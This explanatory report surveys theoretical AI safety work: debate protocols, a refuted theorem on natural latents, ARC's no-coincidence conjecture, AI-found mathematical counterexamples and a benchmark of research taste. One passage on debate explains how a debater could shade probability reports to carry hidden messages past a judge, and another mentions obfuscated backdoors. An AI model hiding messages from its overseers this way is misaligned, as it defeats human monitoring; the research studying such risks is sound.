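The anonymous reviewer who found the gap in MIRI's Lemma 7 suggested a repair. Li, Xun and Chen continued to work on the problem, and within months of the corrected paper they had a better protocol and a proof of its limits. They also introduced a tool from another part of complexity theory. It is unclear whether their success resulted from the Alignment Project's grants, since Li and Xun acknowledge funding from other sources. Li's came from a grant that Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy) made to Scott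 Aaronson.

Other collaborations have given complexity theorists their own reasons to study debate. For *Debate is efficient with your time*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) worked with the complexity theorists Ilan Newman and Mario Szegedy on how much of a debate a judge must read. If Alice writes down the value at every gate of a circuit with about a million gates and Bob points to one error, the judge needs to read only 23 bits. Proving that some problems require slightly more reading than the known minimum would also improve the best known lower bounds for circuits, which is a central problem in complexity theory. The paper again assumes all-powerful debaters, so it does not address obfuscation.

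Co-authorship makes the criticism somewhat less independent. The only account of the 2025 error is a footnote written jointly by the people who made it and the people who found it. Anyone can check the new proof, so this matters little for correctness, but it matters more for relevance, because someone who has joined a research programme has less reason to say that its whole approach is mistaken. Li and colleagues criticise one shared assumption, arguing that further progress requires more than black-box access to human judgement, but they still assume that a hard question breaks down into subclaims a person can judge correctly.

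The grants involve a similar trade-off. The institute's staff helped shortlisted applicants explain how their work would make AI safer, and offer grant holders a researcher to discuss ideas with. This help provides the context MIRI's reviewers lacked, but it also encourages newcomers to see the problem as the institute does, though the institute invites impossibility results and entirely different approaches.

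Chen, Kalai and Xi, MIT cryptographers outside the collaboration, raised one of the broader challenges. They doubted that two AI systems would be equally capable or that one of them would be truthful. They designed proofs with a single prover for computations whose result stays the same when a small fraction of the black box's answers are wrong. Earlier work had shown that no such method can cover every computation, because some results depend on every answer being right. Li and colleagues point out that this robustness is a special case of their own condition. Two groups using different protocols therefore met much the same obstacle, which is better evidence of its importance than either result alone.

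Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026), in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate*, accept that debate can produce correct verdicts but ask what else the debaters might communicate. The theorems about debate only concern who wins, so they don't rule out hidden messages. In doubly-efficient debate, one debater may have to report a probability at each step, and the judge must tolerate small inaccuracies. That debater can shade the reports slightly to carry a hidden message and still be likely to win, and the amount of hidden information can grow in proportion to the number of rounds. Holland and colleagues propose a check for persistent bias, which limits this strategy but doesn't eliminate hidden messages.

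*Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (2026) questions the basic comparison with complexity theory. It argues that AI systems' main advantage over people is likely to be what they have learned about the world, more than how much they can compute, so a theory of oversight should start from learning. Barnes and Christiano had encountered this problem in the physics debates. An expert may distrust an argument because similar approaches have often failed before, but be unable to turn that experience into steps a judge can check.

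## A refuted theorem about natural latents

Changing a definition was enough to fix the error in the debate theorem. But in August 2025 John Wentworth and David Lorell, who work on a different theoretical agenda, published a false theorem. The larger result they had built on it then went without a proof for most of a year.

Wentworth studies natural abstractions. An abstraction is a summary that leaves out most of the detail. The temperature of a gas, for example, summarises the motion of its molecules without describing each one. Wentworth hypothesises that people, AI systems and many other minds learn similar abstractions, because few details about a thing affect anything far away from it. If so, people might be able to recognise their own concepts inside an AI.

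### One temperature, two thermometers

In *Natural Latents*, Wentworth and Lorell (2025) imagine two agents that predict the same observations but may explain them with different hidden variables, called latents, and ask when one agent can be sure that its latent is a function of the other's.

Suppose two thermometers in a room display whole degrees, and each is a degree off one time in a hundred, independently of the other. Call the readings *X*₁ and *X*₂, and let Λ be the true temperature, rounded to the nearest degree. Λ is a natural latent if it meets two conditions. The first is mediation: once you know Λ, neither reading tells you anything about the other. The second is redundancy: either reading alone is enough to work out Λ. In symbols,

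*I*(*X*₁; *X*₂ | Λ) = 0, and *H*(Λ | *X*₁) = *H*(Λ | *X*₂) = 0.

*H* measures the uncertainty that remains about something, and *I* measures the information two things share, both in bits. A fair coin flip has one bit of uncertainty. Here mediation holds exactly because the thermometers' errors are independent. Redundancy holds only approximately because one reading leaves about 0.09 bits of uncertainty about Λ if all temperatures were equally likely beforehand.

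Wentworth and Lorell proved that any latent that satisfies mediation determines any latent that satisfies redundancy. In the thermometer example, anything that can be learned from either thermometer alone can also be learned from whatever explains why their readings agree. An AI could therefore describe the room in its own terms, but if its latent explained the agreement, one could recover the rounded temperature from it, at least approximately.

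Wentworth and Lorell's version of March 2025 had used a weaker, "stochastic" form of redundancy. It requires only that, once you have one reading, the other adds nothing about Λ:

*I*(Λ; *X*₂ | *X*₁) = *I*(Λ; *X*₁ | *X*₂) = 0.

The temperature to a thousandth of a degree does as well by this standard as the rounded temperature, since the second reading adds about 0.07 bits in both cases. But the finer temperature badly fails the stronger, "deterministic" condition, because one reading leaves about ten bits of uncertainty about it.

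Deterministic latents gave cleaner theorems, but stochastic ones covered more cases. Wentworth and Lorell hoped to get both advantages by proving that whenever a stochastic natural latent exists, a deterministic one also exists, with errors only a few times larger. In the thermometer example, rounding turns the stochastic latent into a deterministic one.

### The review of 2023

Lawrence Chan, Leon Lang and Erik Jenner, who also worked on AI safety, had reviewed the agenda in 2023. They discussed it with Wentworth, showed him a draft and wrote out formal proofs of two theorems he had only sketched. They were troubled that his claims for the theorems went beyond what the theorems established, and they disagreed with his description of the core theory as "80% nailed down".

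Some of the theorems held only in an infinite limit. Someone a few feet from a turning gear can see how fast it spins, but in another galaxy that information is lost in noise, so a theorem about infinite distance can't be used to reason about the gear. The definitions also depended on how one divides the world into variables. If two particles are always on the same side of a line, the position of either reveals which side both are on. This redundancy can vanish if one instead describes the particles by their centre of mass and the distance between them.

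Another objection came from cryptography. A one-way permutation scrambles a message without losing information, but nobody can feasibly unscramble it. Two minds could likewise hold the same information in forms that neither could translate, and Wentworth's theorems accounted only for information. The reviewers also worried about the lack of major experiments, since Wentworth had begun developing the theory to run them.

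Wentworth accepted much of this. He fully agreed about infinite limits and about how minds encode abstractions, said he was already working on both, and admitted he had been "a bit overexcited" when he made one of the stronger claims. He disagreed about the choice of variables because he thought the layout of space provides a natural way to divide things up. A physicist who commented on the review said that researchers on quantum mechanics face a similar problem and rely on space in the same way. One reviewer remained doubtful because a centre of mass seemed a perfectly reasonable variable.

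Wentworth and the reviewer also disagreed about rigour. Wentworth thought it was a mistake to formalise an idea before finding the right formalism, and said academics put too much effort into making work defensible. The reviewer replied that more precision would help Wentworth reach true and useful results sooner. Wentworth later conceded that the finite case had been harder than he expected.

The 2025 work handled finite cases by attaching a numerical error to every condition, and its claims were now exact enough to refute. It did not resolve the other two objections, because *Natural Latents* assumes that both agents divide the world into the same observations and still measures information without accounting for how hard it is to extract.

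### Two small bounties

In *$500 Bounty Problem* (April 2025), Wentworth and Lorell offered $500 for a proof that stochastic natural latents imply deterministic ones. In May, *$500 + $500 Bounty Problem* added a harder conjecture, that there is always a largest redundant variable, which contains nearly all the information that any other redundant variable has about the observations. A good enough solution would earn both prizes. They wanted errors to grow only by a small factor, such as two or three, and said they might pay part of the money for a counterexample, depending on how thoroughly it refuted the idea.

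One reader sketched a counterexample to the harder conjecture, in which one observation is a long list of coin flips and the other is a copy with occasional mistakes. A variable that records a single flip is nearly redundant. The largest redundant variable would have to cover every flip, and its errors would add up as the list grew. The reader had not ruled out that another variable could avoid this problem.

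On August 22 Wentworth and Lorell published their own proof and amended the notice of the first bounty to say that they had claimed the money themselves.

### The resampling theorem

That proof relied on a theorem they had posted a day earlier in Wentworth and Lorell's *Resampling Conserves Redundancy (Approximately)*. To resample a latent, look only at *X*₂, work out how likely each value of Λ is, and draw one at random. Call the result Λ′. Once you know *X*₂, *X*₁ cannot tell you anything more about Λ′, so one of the two stochastic redundancy conditions now holds perfectly. The theorem concerned the other. If both of the original errors were at most *ε*, it said, then

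*I*(Λ′; *X*₂ | *X*₁) ≤ 9*ε*.

These errors are examples of the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures the cost of predicting with a distribution *Q* when the true distribution is *P*:

*D*(*P* ‖ *Q*) = Σ *P*(*x*) ln(*P*(*x*)/*Q*(*x*)).

It is awkward to work with because, unlike a distance, it can be larger between two distributions than the sum of its values from the first to a third and from the third to the second. The proof got around this in three steps.

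1. Show Λ only a small fraction of the time and a blank otherwise. Every error shrinks by the same factor, so if the theorem failed anywhere, it would also fail for tiny errors. It is therefore enough to prove it for those.
2. When the errors are tiny, replace the divergence with 2Σ(√*P* − √*Q*)², which is twice the square of an ordinary distance.
3. Get from one distribution to the other in three moves, each of length at most √(*ε*/2) on average. The whole journey is at most 3√(*ε*/2), and squaring and doubling this gives 9*ε*.

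The second step is wrong. The approximation is accurate only when the ratio of each outcome's probabilities under *P* and *Q* is close to 1, and the first step doesn't change that ratio because it multiplies both probabilities by the same number. Suppose there are only two outcomes, and one is rare but 10,000 times likelier under *P* than under *Q*. If the rare outcome is made even rarer under both by the same factor, the KL divergence remains about four times the approximation.

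An invented example shows how this breaks the theorem. Over a million days, one thermometer shows "hot" on 99 days, and a second shows "hot" on the same 99 days and one more. When both show "hot", a fuse blows with probability 1/2; otherwise it never blows. Let Λ be whether the fuse blows. The second thermometer adds no information about Λ once you have read the first, while the first adds about a millionth of a bit on average once you have read the second, so *ε* is about a millionth.

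Now resample from the second thermometer. On the one odd day, Λ′ has almost an even chance of being "blown". Someone who had read only the first thermometer, which shows "normal", would have put the chance at one in two million. The second thermometer has become much more informative, and the error is now about ten millionths of a bit, which is more than 9*ε*. If the same hundred days were spread over a billion, the error would be about 15*ε*, and it keeps growing as the odd day becomes rarer. (The theorem required every combination of values to be possible, but giving the impossible ones minute probabilities barely changes these figures.)

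### Eight weeks to find the flaw

Jeremy Gillen had commented early on the post that the first step felt "like magic" and that he was "kinda suspicious" of it. He and Alfred Harwood were starting a project with Dovetail, an agent foundations group. Gillen and Harwood (2026) explain in *Small Steps Towards Proving Stochastic → Deterministic Natural Latent* that they had meant to try for the bounty. When Wentworth and Lorell closed it, Gillen and Harwood decided to study the proof and improve its bounds instead.

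They found the flaw after about 20 hours and spent several more days confirming it. On the computer, they had found a case in which the error grew more than tenfold, with nearly all the probability on one outcome. Gillen was convinced that this was a rounding error and spent a full day looking for it in his code. In the comments on *Resampling Conserves Redundancy (Approximately)*, the theorem's authors said they had seen similar cases and dismissed them for the same reason. Their own plots had suggested that the error grew at most about eightfold.

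Gillen and Harwood posted the counterexample in mid-October, about eight weeks after the theorem appeared. Wentworth and Lorell at first thought the flaw might not be fatal, but they checked the code, accepted the counterexample and posted public updates on their progress. With Lorell's help, the critics found cases in which the error grew without limit, some with probabilities as small as 10⁻⁹¹. The theorem therefore could not be fixed by using a larger constant. MIRI's theorem, by contrast, had still held after a reviewer found a gap in its proof in 2016. Wentworth and Lorell soon put more than 80% on the flaw being fatal for "a pretty big chunk of our theory".

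Gillen and Harwood worked in the field but were not part of the project. They took up the problem to practise proofs about natural latents, and ARIA, a British government research agency, funded Harwood's share of the work. Neither presented himself as an expert in information theory.

### A different distance

On October 31 Lorell (2025), in *Resampling Conserves Redundancy & Mediation (Approximately) Under the Jensen-Shannon Divergence*, proved a version of the theorem with another measure of error. The Jensen–Shannon divergence compares each of two distributions with their average and takes the mean of the two results:

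*JS*(*P*, *Q*) = ½*D*(*P* ‖ *M*) + ½*D*(*Q* ‖ *M*), where *M* = ½(*P* + *Q*).

The average gives every outcome at least half the probability that either distribution does, so the ratios inside the logarithms never exceed two. The square root of this divergence is also a true distance, so Lorell could add up short moves without approximation. If the two redundancy errors of the original latent are *ε*₁ and *ε*₂, resampling from *X*₁ removes the first and leaves the second at no more than (2√*ε*₁ + √*ε*₂)². When the errors are equal, this bound is nine times either one, the same factor as in the false theorem. Lorell proved a matching bound for mediation, which the August theorem had not covered.

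Readers tested the new bounds by computer and found no counterexample. It is less clear whether this was the right theorem to prove. One commenter argued that KL divergence suits this subject because it measures the loss a mind incurs by predicting with the wrong model, and a mind under pressure to predict well would try to keep that loss low. Lorell admitted that the Jensen–Shannon version looked "somewhat ad-hoc" by comparison and was not sure the programme should switch to it.

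### What had depended on it

The August 22 proof, Wentworth and Lorell's *(∃ Stochastic Natural Latent) Implies (∃ Deterministic Natural Latent)*, began by resampling a latent so that one condition held exactly. It then improved the latent until no error could fall without another rising, and merged any values that made the same predictions. The later steps did not work without the first. Wentworth and Lorell had been stuck on the problem for months and expected nearly all their later work on natural latents to build on the result.

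They had already rewritten *Natural Latents* around deterministic latents because they believed this lost no generality. The paper's theorems do not use resampling, so the refutation does not affect them. But it removed the authors' reason for thinking that the theorems applied as widely as the older, messier ones. They added a note to the online version of *Natural Latents* saying that the proof had a fatal flaw and the problem was still open.

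Gillen and Harwood then tried to prove the larger result themselves. In *Alfred Harwood's Shortform*, Harwood considered two deterministic latents that are always available. One copies a single observation, which works well if the two observations nearly always agree, and the other is a constant, which works well if they are nearly independent. If stochastic latents could never do much better than the better of these two, the conjecture would follow. But a reader pointed out that two strings of random bits might share their first half and differ in the second. The shared half is a perfect natural latent, while copying a whole string or using a constant gives a large error.

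As of January 2026 they had no proof, but in their numerical searches the best deterministic latent never had more than about 1.82 times the total error of the best stochastic one. They thought one of their approaches might work for someone "more comfortable than us at manipulating information-theoretic inequalities".

There is no sign that an established information theorist worked on this problem, although it is close to their field. A reader of the second bounty notice recognised it as a generalisation of Gács–Körner common information, a standard measure of how much information one can extract exactly from either of two variables, and warned that information theorists had struggled for years to define redundancy among several variables. Wentworth had told the 2023 reviewers that one large part of that literature was of little use to him because it dealt with small systems, though by 2025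 he was working on a problem with only two observations. *Natural abstractions*, an overview of the area, lists a 2025 talk on identifying abstractions by Fernando Rosas, who studies information in complex systems, but nothing suggests that he examined these theorems. The same overview estimates that the whole area has between one and ten full-time researchers.

AI eventually produced a proof. Lorell (2026) announced it in August 2026, in *Redux: Stochastic Natural Latent Implies Deterministic*, after about a month of work with language models. The proof, written in Lean, shows that for any two observations with finitely many values, some deterministic latent has a total error at most 1,771 times that of any stochastic latent. A reader who had independently written a formal statement of the conjecture confirmed that the proof covered that statement. Other readers, also using AI, cut the factor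 to 698 and then to 96, and showed that it cannot be lower than 1.948.

Even a factor of 96 is too large for most purposes, because an error of a hundredth of a bit could become an error of almost a whole bit. No one yet has a readable explanation of the proof. Lorell had not gone through its details carefully, and when a reader asked why such a simple statement was so hard to prove, he had no idea. One person who worked on lowering the factor doubted that the problem mattered much to the wider agenda.

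## The computational no-coincidence conjecture

Part of the Alignment Research Center's (ARC's) programme depends on the claim that if a neural network does something very surprising, its structure contains an explanation. Nobody has proved or refuted this claim. In 2023 ARC's researchers turned it into a precise conjecture about logic circuits, which Eric Neyman of ARC presented to complexity theorists in 2025 in *A computational no-coincidence principle*.

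### Reasons that fall short of proof

Mathematicians often have good grounds for believing things they cannot prove. For example, they can estimate the number of twin primes (pairs of primes that differ by two, such as 11 and 13) below a million. Near a large number *N*, roughly one number in ln *N* is prime. If *N* and *N* + 2 were prime independently of each other, both would be prime about once in every (ln *N*)² numbers. Adding up these chances gives about 6,200 pairs below a million. But the two events are connected, because *N* + 2 is odd whenever *N* is, and divisibility by 3, 5 and other primes creates similar links. Correcting for all of these links raises the estimate to about 8,250, close to the true number of 8,169.

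ARC calls this kind of reasoning a heuristic argument. It starts from the presumption that quantities are independent, and anyone who notices a connection between them can improve the estimate. ARC would like to make such arguments precise enough for a computer to check, the way computers can already check proofs.

ARC wants to explain neural networks in the same way. A trained model such as GPT-4 predicts its training text far better than a network with random weights would. ARC hopes to account for this entirely from the model's internal structure, a plan that assumes such an explanation exists. Other programs would use the explanation to estimate the risk of rare failures and to detect anomalies, so people would not need to understand it.

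ARC's reason for this assumption comes from the mathematician Timothy Gowers, who had asked what Löb's theorem had to do with AI. Gowers proposed that if an apparently outrageous coincidence occurs in mathematics, there is a reason for it. For example, mathematicians expect each digit to make up a tenth of the decimal expansion of π, although they have no proof. If 3 made up 11% instead, they would look for an explanation and expect to find one.

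### The conjecture

ARC's version concerns reversible circuits. A logic gate is reversible if its output always determines its input. An AND gate is not reversible, because three different inputs give the output 0. The Toffoli gate, which flips its third bit if the first two are both 1, is reversible because applying it again undoes the change. A circuit built only from reversible gates never sends two different inputs to the same output.

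Take a reversible circuit *C* with 3*n* bits of input and 3*n* bits of output. Call an input a hit if it ends in *n* zeros and the circuit's output for it also ends in *n* zeros. The circuit has property *P* if it has no hits at all. ARC conjectures that there is a polynomial-time program *V*, the verifier, that receives a circuit and a string of advice and meets two conditions:

1. For every circuit with property *P*, some advice of polynomial length makes *V* accept.
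2. For 99% of random reversible circuits, no advice makes *V* accept.

The advice plays the part of the reason in Gowers's principle, and property *P* is the outrageous coincidence. Suppose *n* is 10, so the circuit has 30 bits. There are 2²⁰, or 1,048,576, inputs that end in ten zeros. If the circuit scrambles its inputs thoroughly, each has a one in 1,024 chance of producing an output that ends in ten zeros, so one would expect about 1,024 hits. The chance of none is roughly

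(1 − 1/1,024)^1,048,576 ≈ e^−1,024,

which is a decimal point followed by 444 zeros before the first other digit.

There are enough small circuits that some should still have the property by luck, but this becomes very unlikely for larger ones. ARC suggests drawing random circuits with *n*² layers, each containing *n* gates that act on three bits apiece. For *n* = 10 this allows about e^15,000 different circuits, easily enough for some to have the property by luck. But as *n* increases, the chance that a random circuit has no hits falls much faster than the number of circuits grows. For *n* = 20 there are about e^130,000 circuits, each with a chance of about e^−1,048,576, so one would not expect even one to have the property by luck.

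But some circuits do have the property. For example, a circuit that flips every bit turns the final zeros into ones, so it obviously has no hits. ARC conjectures that every circuit with the property has some structure that short advice can describe, and that most random circuits have no such structure.

One reader of *A computational no-coincidence principle* objected that many mathematical truths have no explanation shorter than checking them. Jacob Hilton of ARC replied that this is a problem only if the truth is surprising. If 1,024 statements each have a 1% chance of being true, about ten will be, and nobody needs to explain why. ARC chose a property so unlikely that large circuits should never have it by chance. The reader was not persuaded, and thought any system for checking heuristic arguments would leave some apparent coincidences unexplained, as systems for checking proofs do.

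### Two versions that failed

Neyman described two earlier attempts to state the conjecture. The first concerned ordinary circuits with a single output bit, and the coincidence was that the circuit outputs 1 on every input. A verifier could test the circuit on a few dozen inputs and accept if every output was 1. It would need no advice to accept every circuit with the property and almost never accept one that behaved randomly, which would make the conjecture true but uninteresting.

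The property was also not much of a coincidence. In an ordinary circuit, gates such as AND can merge two different inputs, and no later gate can separate them, so after enough layers many random circuits give the same output whatever the input.

In the second version, the circuit had 2*n* input bits and *n* output bits, and the coincidence was that it never output all zeros. Sampling no longer helps, because a circuit that behaved randomly would output all zeros only once in 2^*n* tries. For *n* = 100, nobody could run enough tests to expect to see that output. But random circuits still merge inputs, so the second problem remained. Reversible gates solve that problem because they never merge inputs.

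ARC had also tried a simpler setting, counting triangles in a random network of points and lines. Suppose there are three groups of 10,000 points, and each possible line between points in different groups exists with probability 1/100. The expected number of triangles is about a million, give or take a few thousand, so well over ten million would be an outrageous coincidence. ARC's researchers proved a no-coincidence principle for this case, with a verifier fast enough to read the list of lines but not to count the triangles directly. They concluded that the setting was too simple to be interesting and moved on to circuits.

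### The link to NP and coNP

Whether a circuit has property *P* is a coNP question, since a single hit proves that it does not. It is also as hard as any coNP question. To see why, take an ordinary circuit *D* that reads *n* bits and outputs 0 or 1. Build a reversible circuit *C* that acts on three blocks of *n* bits, *x*, *y* and *z*:

*C*(*x*, *y*, *z*) = (*x*, *y*, *z*) if *D*(*x*) = 1, and (*x*, *y*, *z* with every bit flipped) if *D*(*x*) = 0.

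Running *C* twice restores the input, so *C* is reversible. An input can be a hit only if *z* is all zeros. If *D*(*x*) = 1, the zeros survive and the input is a hit. If *D*(*x*) = 0, they become ones and it is not. So *C* has property *P* exactly when *D* never outputs 1, or in the usual term, when *D* is unsatisfiable. (ARC's footnote has "satisfiable", which is a slip.)

For instance, if *D* checks whether *x* encodes a valid three-colouring of a map, *C* has property *P* exactly when the map has no valid three-colouring. If the verifier had to reject every circuit with a hit, its advice would be a short proof that the map cannot be three-coloured, and the same method would give short proofs for every coNP question. NP would then equal coNP, which most complexity theorists think is false, as do ARC's researchers.

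They still believe their conjecture because the verifier is allowed to make some mistakes. Hilton explained that the verifier only needs to detect some structure that could produce property *P*. The map-colouring circuit looks nothing like a random one, so the verifier can accept it without knowing whether the map is colourable. Such circuits are so rare among random ones that the verifier can accept them and still meet the 99% requirement.

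In another example, a circuit leaves its first *n* bits alone and scrambles the other 2*n*. Only 2^*n* settings of the scrambled bits can lead to a hit, each with probability 1/2^*n*, so the expected number of hits is one and the chance of none is about 37%. The verifier may be unable to tell which of these circuits have property *P*, but it can accept them all, even though most of them lack the property.

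### How theorists received it

In the comments, Neyman called the conjecture "spicy" because many theoretical computer scientists think it is false. He had done his doctorate in Columbia's theory group and had discussed the conjecture with a few professors. His comment shows that experts are sceptical, but it gives ARC's critics little they can use, because he did not name the professors or report their arguments.

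In public notes, Alek Westover expected the principle to hold for many compressible systems, but not in general. One attempted counterexample appears to have used random logical formulas with so many conditions that almost certainly nothing satisfies them. Proofs that such formulas are unsatisfiable are usually exponentially long. Westover later marked the early attempts as not counting, after learning from Hilton that the property must be very unlikely according to a heuristic argument. These formulas are expected to be unsatisfiable. The later attempts did not refute the principle either.

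Another reader pointed out that a verifier that rejects everything would satisfy the conjecture if the random circuits were made only of Toffoli gates. A Toffoli gate changes nothing unless two of its bits are 1, so these circuits always send all zeros to all zeros and therefore always have a hit. ARC avoids this by choosing each gate from all 40,320 reversible gates on three bits, seven-eighths of which change an input of three zeros. Still, the example qualifies ARC's suggestion that the exact distribution probably doesn't matter much.

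Several readers found the figure of 99% arbitrary. In *Amplifying the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture*, Glauber De Bona tried to show that the conjecture implies a stronger version of itself. Suppose a verifier wrongly accepts 1% of the circuits that have hits. The advice and a hit together prove that the verifier has wrongly accepted a circuit, so recognising these mistakes is an NP problem. De Bona could therefore translate any circuit into a second one that has a hit exactly when the verifier wrongly accepts the first.

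The improved verifier checks both circuits and accepts only if both pass. A circuit with property *P* still passes, because its translation has property *P* too. A wrongly accepted circuit has a translation with a hit, so the verifier may still reject it when checking the translation. If each round catches a tenth of the remaining mistakes, 44 rounds reduce the error rate from one in 100 to about one in 10,000.

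The argument needs the extra assumption that the verifier catches at least some fixed fraction of its mistakes in every round. It might catch none if the translations all look structured. De Bona thought the assumption reasonable and leaned towards the conjecture being false. Hilton replied that he found the stronger version plausible too, so even a proof without the assumption would not make him much less confident in the principle. He also did not see why the assumption should be true.

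De Bona mentioned another variant, with stronger assumptions, in which the verifier's running time would grow very slowly as its errors became rarer. Neyman pointed out that one could then make the error rate smaller than the fraction of all circuits that a single circuit represents, so the verifier would make no mistakes. The conjecture would then be equivalent to NP = coNP, so most theorists would conclude that it was false. Neyman doubted that anyone could establish this so easily.

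The most substantial outside contribution came from John Dunbar and Scott Aaronson at the University of Texas. In *Wide Neural Networks as a Baseline for the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture* (2025), they looked for a version of the conjecture about neural networks instead of reversible circuits. They needed random networks whose outputs on different inputs are almost independent, and found that this independence depends on the activation function, the rule each artificial neuron applies to its input.

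ReLU, a common nonlinear rule, replaces negative numbers with zero. In a very wide random network, it makes different inputs look more alike at each layer. A correlation of 0.5 rises to about 0.61 after one layer and eventually approaches 1. Subtracting about 0.4 from ReLU's output makes its average zero, and the same correlation then falls to about 0.43 after one layer and eventually approaches zero. Dunbar and Aaronson proved that, under standard settings, a nonlinear rule shrinks correlations towards zero exactly when its average output is zero.

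They proposed a version of the conjecture that uses such networks, in which the coincidence is that no input in a given set produces an output whose numbers are all negative. They did not take a position on whether this version is true. In their view, if it is true, that would be evidence that rare behaviour leaves detectable structure. If it is false, that would suggest that inscrutable circuits can be common and that AI models probably contain them.

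### Why the conjecture is hard to settle

Explicit attacks refuted the circular-security assumptions, but no single circuit can refute ARC's conjecture, because a critic would need to show that every verifier fails. One reader argued that nobody could prove a specific counterexample. The counterexample would have to be an infinite family of circuits with property *P* that needed ever longer advice, but the proof that they all had the property could itself serve as the advice. Neyman answered that one might still show that every verifier fails on some circuit without identifying the circuit.

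Refuting the conjecture would be very hard. If NP equalled coNP, there would be a perfect verifier and the conjecture would be true, provided that property *P* is as rare as everyone assumes. A refutation would therefore prove that NP and coNP differ, and hence that P ≠ NP. For now, a critic's most realistic option is a refutation that depends on an unproved assumption, as security proofs in cryptography do.

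Proving the conjecture may be no easier. ARC suspects that the conjecture, if true, cannot be proved from the standard axioms of mathematics, because nobody could rule out that some circuit has property *P* by luck. ARC hopes instead to find a particular verifier that people have good reason to trust. In its experiments, Neyman and his colleagues sampled small circuits with the property and could immediately see why they had it. This is encouraging, but the reason may not be so easy to see in large circuits.

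There is no sign of a proof or a refutation as of late 2026. ARC had stopped working directly on the conjecture by the time it published it, and now concentrates on estimating networks' behaviour more efficiently than sampling can. The underlying principle is still part of its plan. Michael Winer, who wrote ARC's 2026 overview, admitted that ARC's researchers did not fully understand a single non-trivial example of turning structure into useful advice, and wrote that "continued failure will be a huge red flag". In *Returning to ARC*, ARC's executive director nevertheless called the search for mechanistic explanations "an ambitious bet" and expected to spend the next six months pursuing it.

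### Would a refutation change ARC's mind?

ARC wrote that if the conjecture were refuted, it might lose faith that neural networks are explainable and "pivot to a new research direction". It was "not wedded" to the conjecture's wording, which it said it would revise if someone found a trivial solution. In a footnote, ARC added that the conjecture might turn out false for a reason unrelated to explanations.

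These statements are compatible, but they let ARC decide which refutations count. If random reversible circuits often turned out to have property *P*, ARC would probably look for a better property. Hilton said as much when he wrote that ARC would then have to abandon the conjecture, because *P* would no longer be an outrageous coincidence. Koblitz and Menezes complained that cryptographers have similar freedom with their assumptions.

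A refutation that worked for many kinds of circuit, including Dunbar and Aaronson's networks, would be harder to dismiss. ARC could still reply that its plan needs explanations only for networks that people train, while the conjecture covers every circuit with the property, however strange. A precise negative result has changed ARC's course before, when the theorem about obfuscated backdoors led it to seek information beyond the finished weights.

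The conjecture also leaves a practical gap because it concerns whether advice exists, not how to find it. Cryptographers such as Canetti, Chamon and colleagues are trying to obfuscate reversible circuits through many small random changes that preserve their function. Someone who saw only the result might find no structure. But the original circuit and a record of the changes could serve as advice, so obfuscation does not by itself refute the conjecture. ARC hopes to get advice in a similar way, by watching a network during training.

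Another reader questioned whether the explanations would help with safety, which a proof of the conjecture would not settle. A model predicts text well mainly because it has stored many facts, such as that "Obama" usually follows "Barack", so most of the explanation might consist of these facts and reveal little about danger. Neyman agreed that the explanation would include them and said that ARC had not fully worked out the rest.

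### AI systems as refuters

In 2026 AI systems began to refute conjectures that mathematicians had failed to settle for decades. The best-known case is the Jacobian conjecture, which Ott-Heinrich Keller put in its modern form in 1939. It concerns maps that take several numbers and return equally many, each given by a polynomial in the inputs. A map's Jacobian determinant measures how much the map stretches or squeezes space around each point. If the determinant is the same nonzero number everywhere, the map never folds or crushes space near any point. Keller asked whether another polynomial map can always undo such a map.

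On July 19, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic and Harvard announced a counterexample that he had found with the model Claude Fable 5. *On the Density of Polynomial Mappings Satisfying the Jacobian Conjecture* (2026) sets it out. The map sends (*x*, *y*, *z*) to three numbers:

- (1 + *xy*)³*z* + *y*²(1 + *xy*)(4 + 3*xy*)
- *y* + 3*x*(1 + *xy*)²*z* + 3*xy*²(4 + 3*xy*)
- 2*x* − 3*x*²*y* − *x*³*z*

The determinant is −2 everywhere, yet the map sends both (0, 0, −1/4) and (1, −3/2, 13/2) to (−1/4, 0, 0), so it has no inverse. At the second point, *xy* = −3/2, so 1 + *xy* and 4 + 3*xy* both equal −1/2. The first coordinate of the image is therefore −13/16 + 9/16 = −1/4, and the other two are zero. This settles the question for three or more dimensions, but the two-dimensional case was still open in August.

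Several mathematicians soon verified the result, but Akhil Mathew, who had suggested the problem to Alpöge, felt that an explanation was missing. Smithsonian Magazine's *A.I. Disproves a Decades-Old Mathematical Idea* (2026) quotes him as saying that one could check the answer, "but it would be nice to be able to tell a story." Gao (2026) recounts in *Counterexamples to the Jacobian conjecture in dimensions greater than two* that a mathematician named Gallagher found an infinite family of counterexamples the next day, and that by July 23 David Speyer had a geometric explanation based on the tangent lines of a plane curve. Arno van den Essen, who had written a book about the conjecture, later published *An elementary way to find a counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture* (2026).

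This illustrates Gowers's principle well. Every term of the determinant that depends on *x*, *y* or *z* cancels, which looks like an extraordinary coincidence until one knows the geometry. But it is only one example, and mathematicians are more likely to remember the coincidences they managed to explain.

AI systems can also help to refute the kind of assumption cryptographers make. In 2026 Devadas and colleagues proposed a hypothesis about polynomials that equal zero whenever certain rules hold. For example, if one rule is *c* = *ab*, then *c*² − *a*²*b*² must be zero, and one can show this by writing it as (*c* + *ab*)(*c* − *ab*), a multiple of *c* − *ab*. With many rules, such a demonstration might need very large coefficients. The hypothesis was that, for a particular set of rules built from AND gates, the total size of these coefficients never has to be more than polynomially larger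 than that of the original polynomial's coefficients.

In *Low-Norm Nullstellensatz Hypothesis for the AND Code is False*, Jin (2026) proved that it sometimes has to be exponentially larger. ChatGPT 5.5 Pro found the central idea of the proof, which people then checked and rewrote. The cryptography archive received the paper in May.

A search like Alpöge's could not refute ARC's conjecture, but it might provide evidence against it. For *n* = 20, a computer can test all of the roughly one trillion inputs that might be hits. If an AI system found a circuit of that size with no hits and no visible structure, ARC would have a specific case to explain. It would be troubling if nobody could explain it, although the conjecture allows the advice to be long and hard to find.

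### Judging proposals

AI systems have been much less successful at judging which safety research is worth doing. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested this with 92 pairs of research proposals, all written by a Claude model and all for experiments rather than theory. Experienced safety researchers scored the proposals from one to five, discussed disagreements with a partner and revised their scores. *TASTE* kept only pairs that the researchers felt strongly about and whose scores differed by at least two points.

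Random guessing would match the researchers' preference half the time. The best model, Claude Fable 5, matched it 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for another human researcher. Almost all the other models were close to chance, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, which were among the best at general tasks. With so few pairs, each score could be off by about ten percentage points. Fable 5 did better, at 69%, on pairs of proposals that addressed different questions. When both addressed the same question, models seemed to give too much weight to how directly each proposal answered it.

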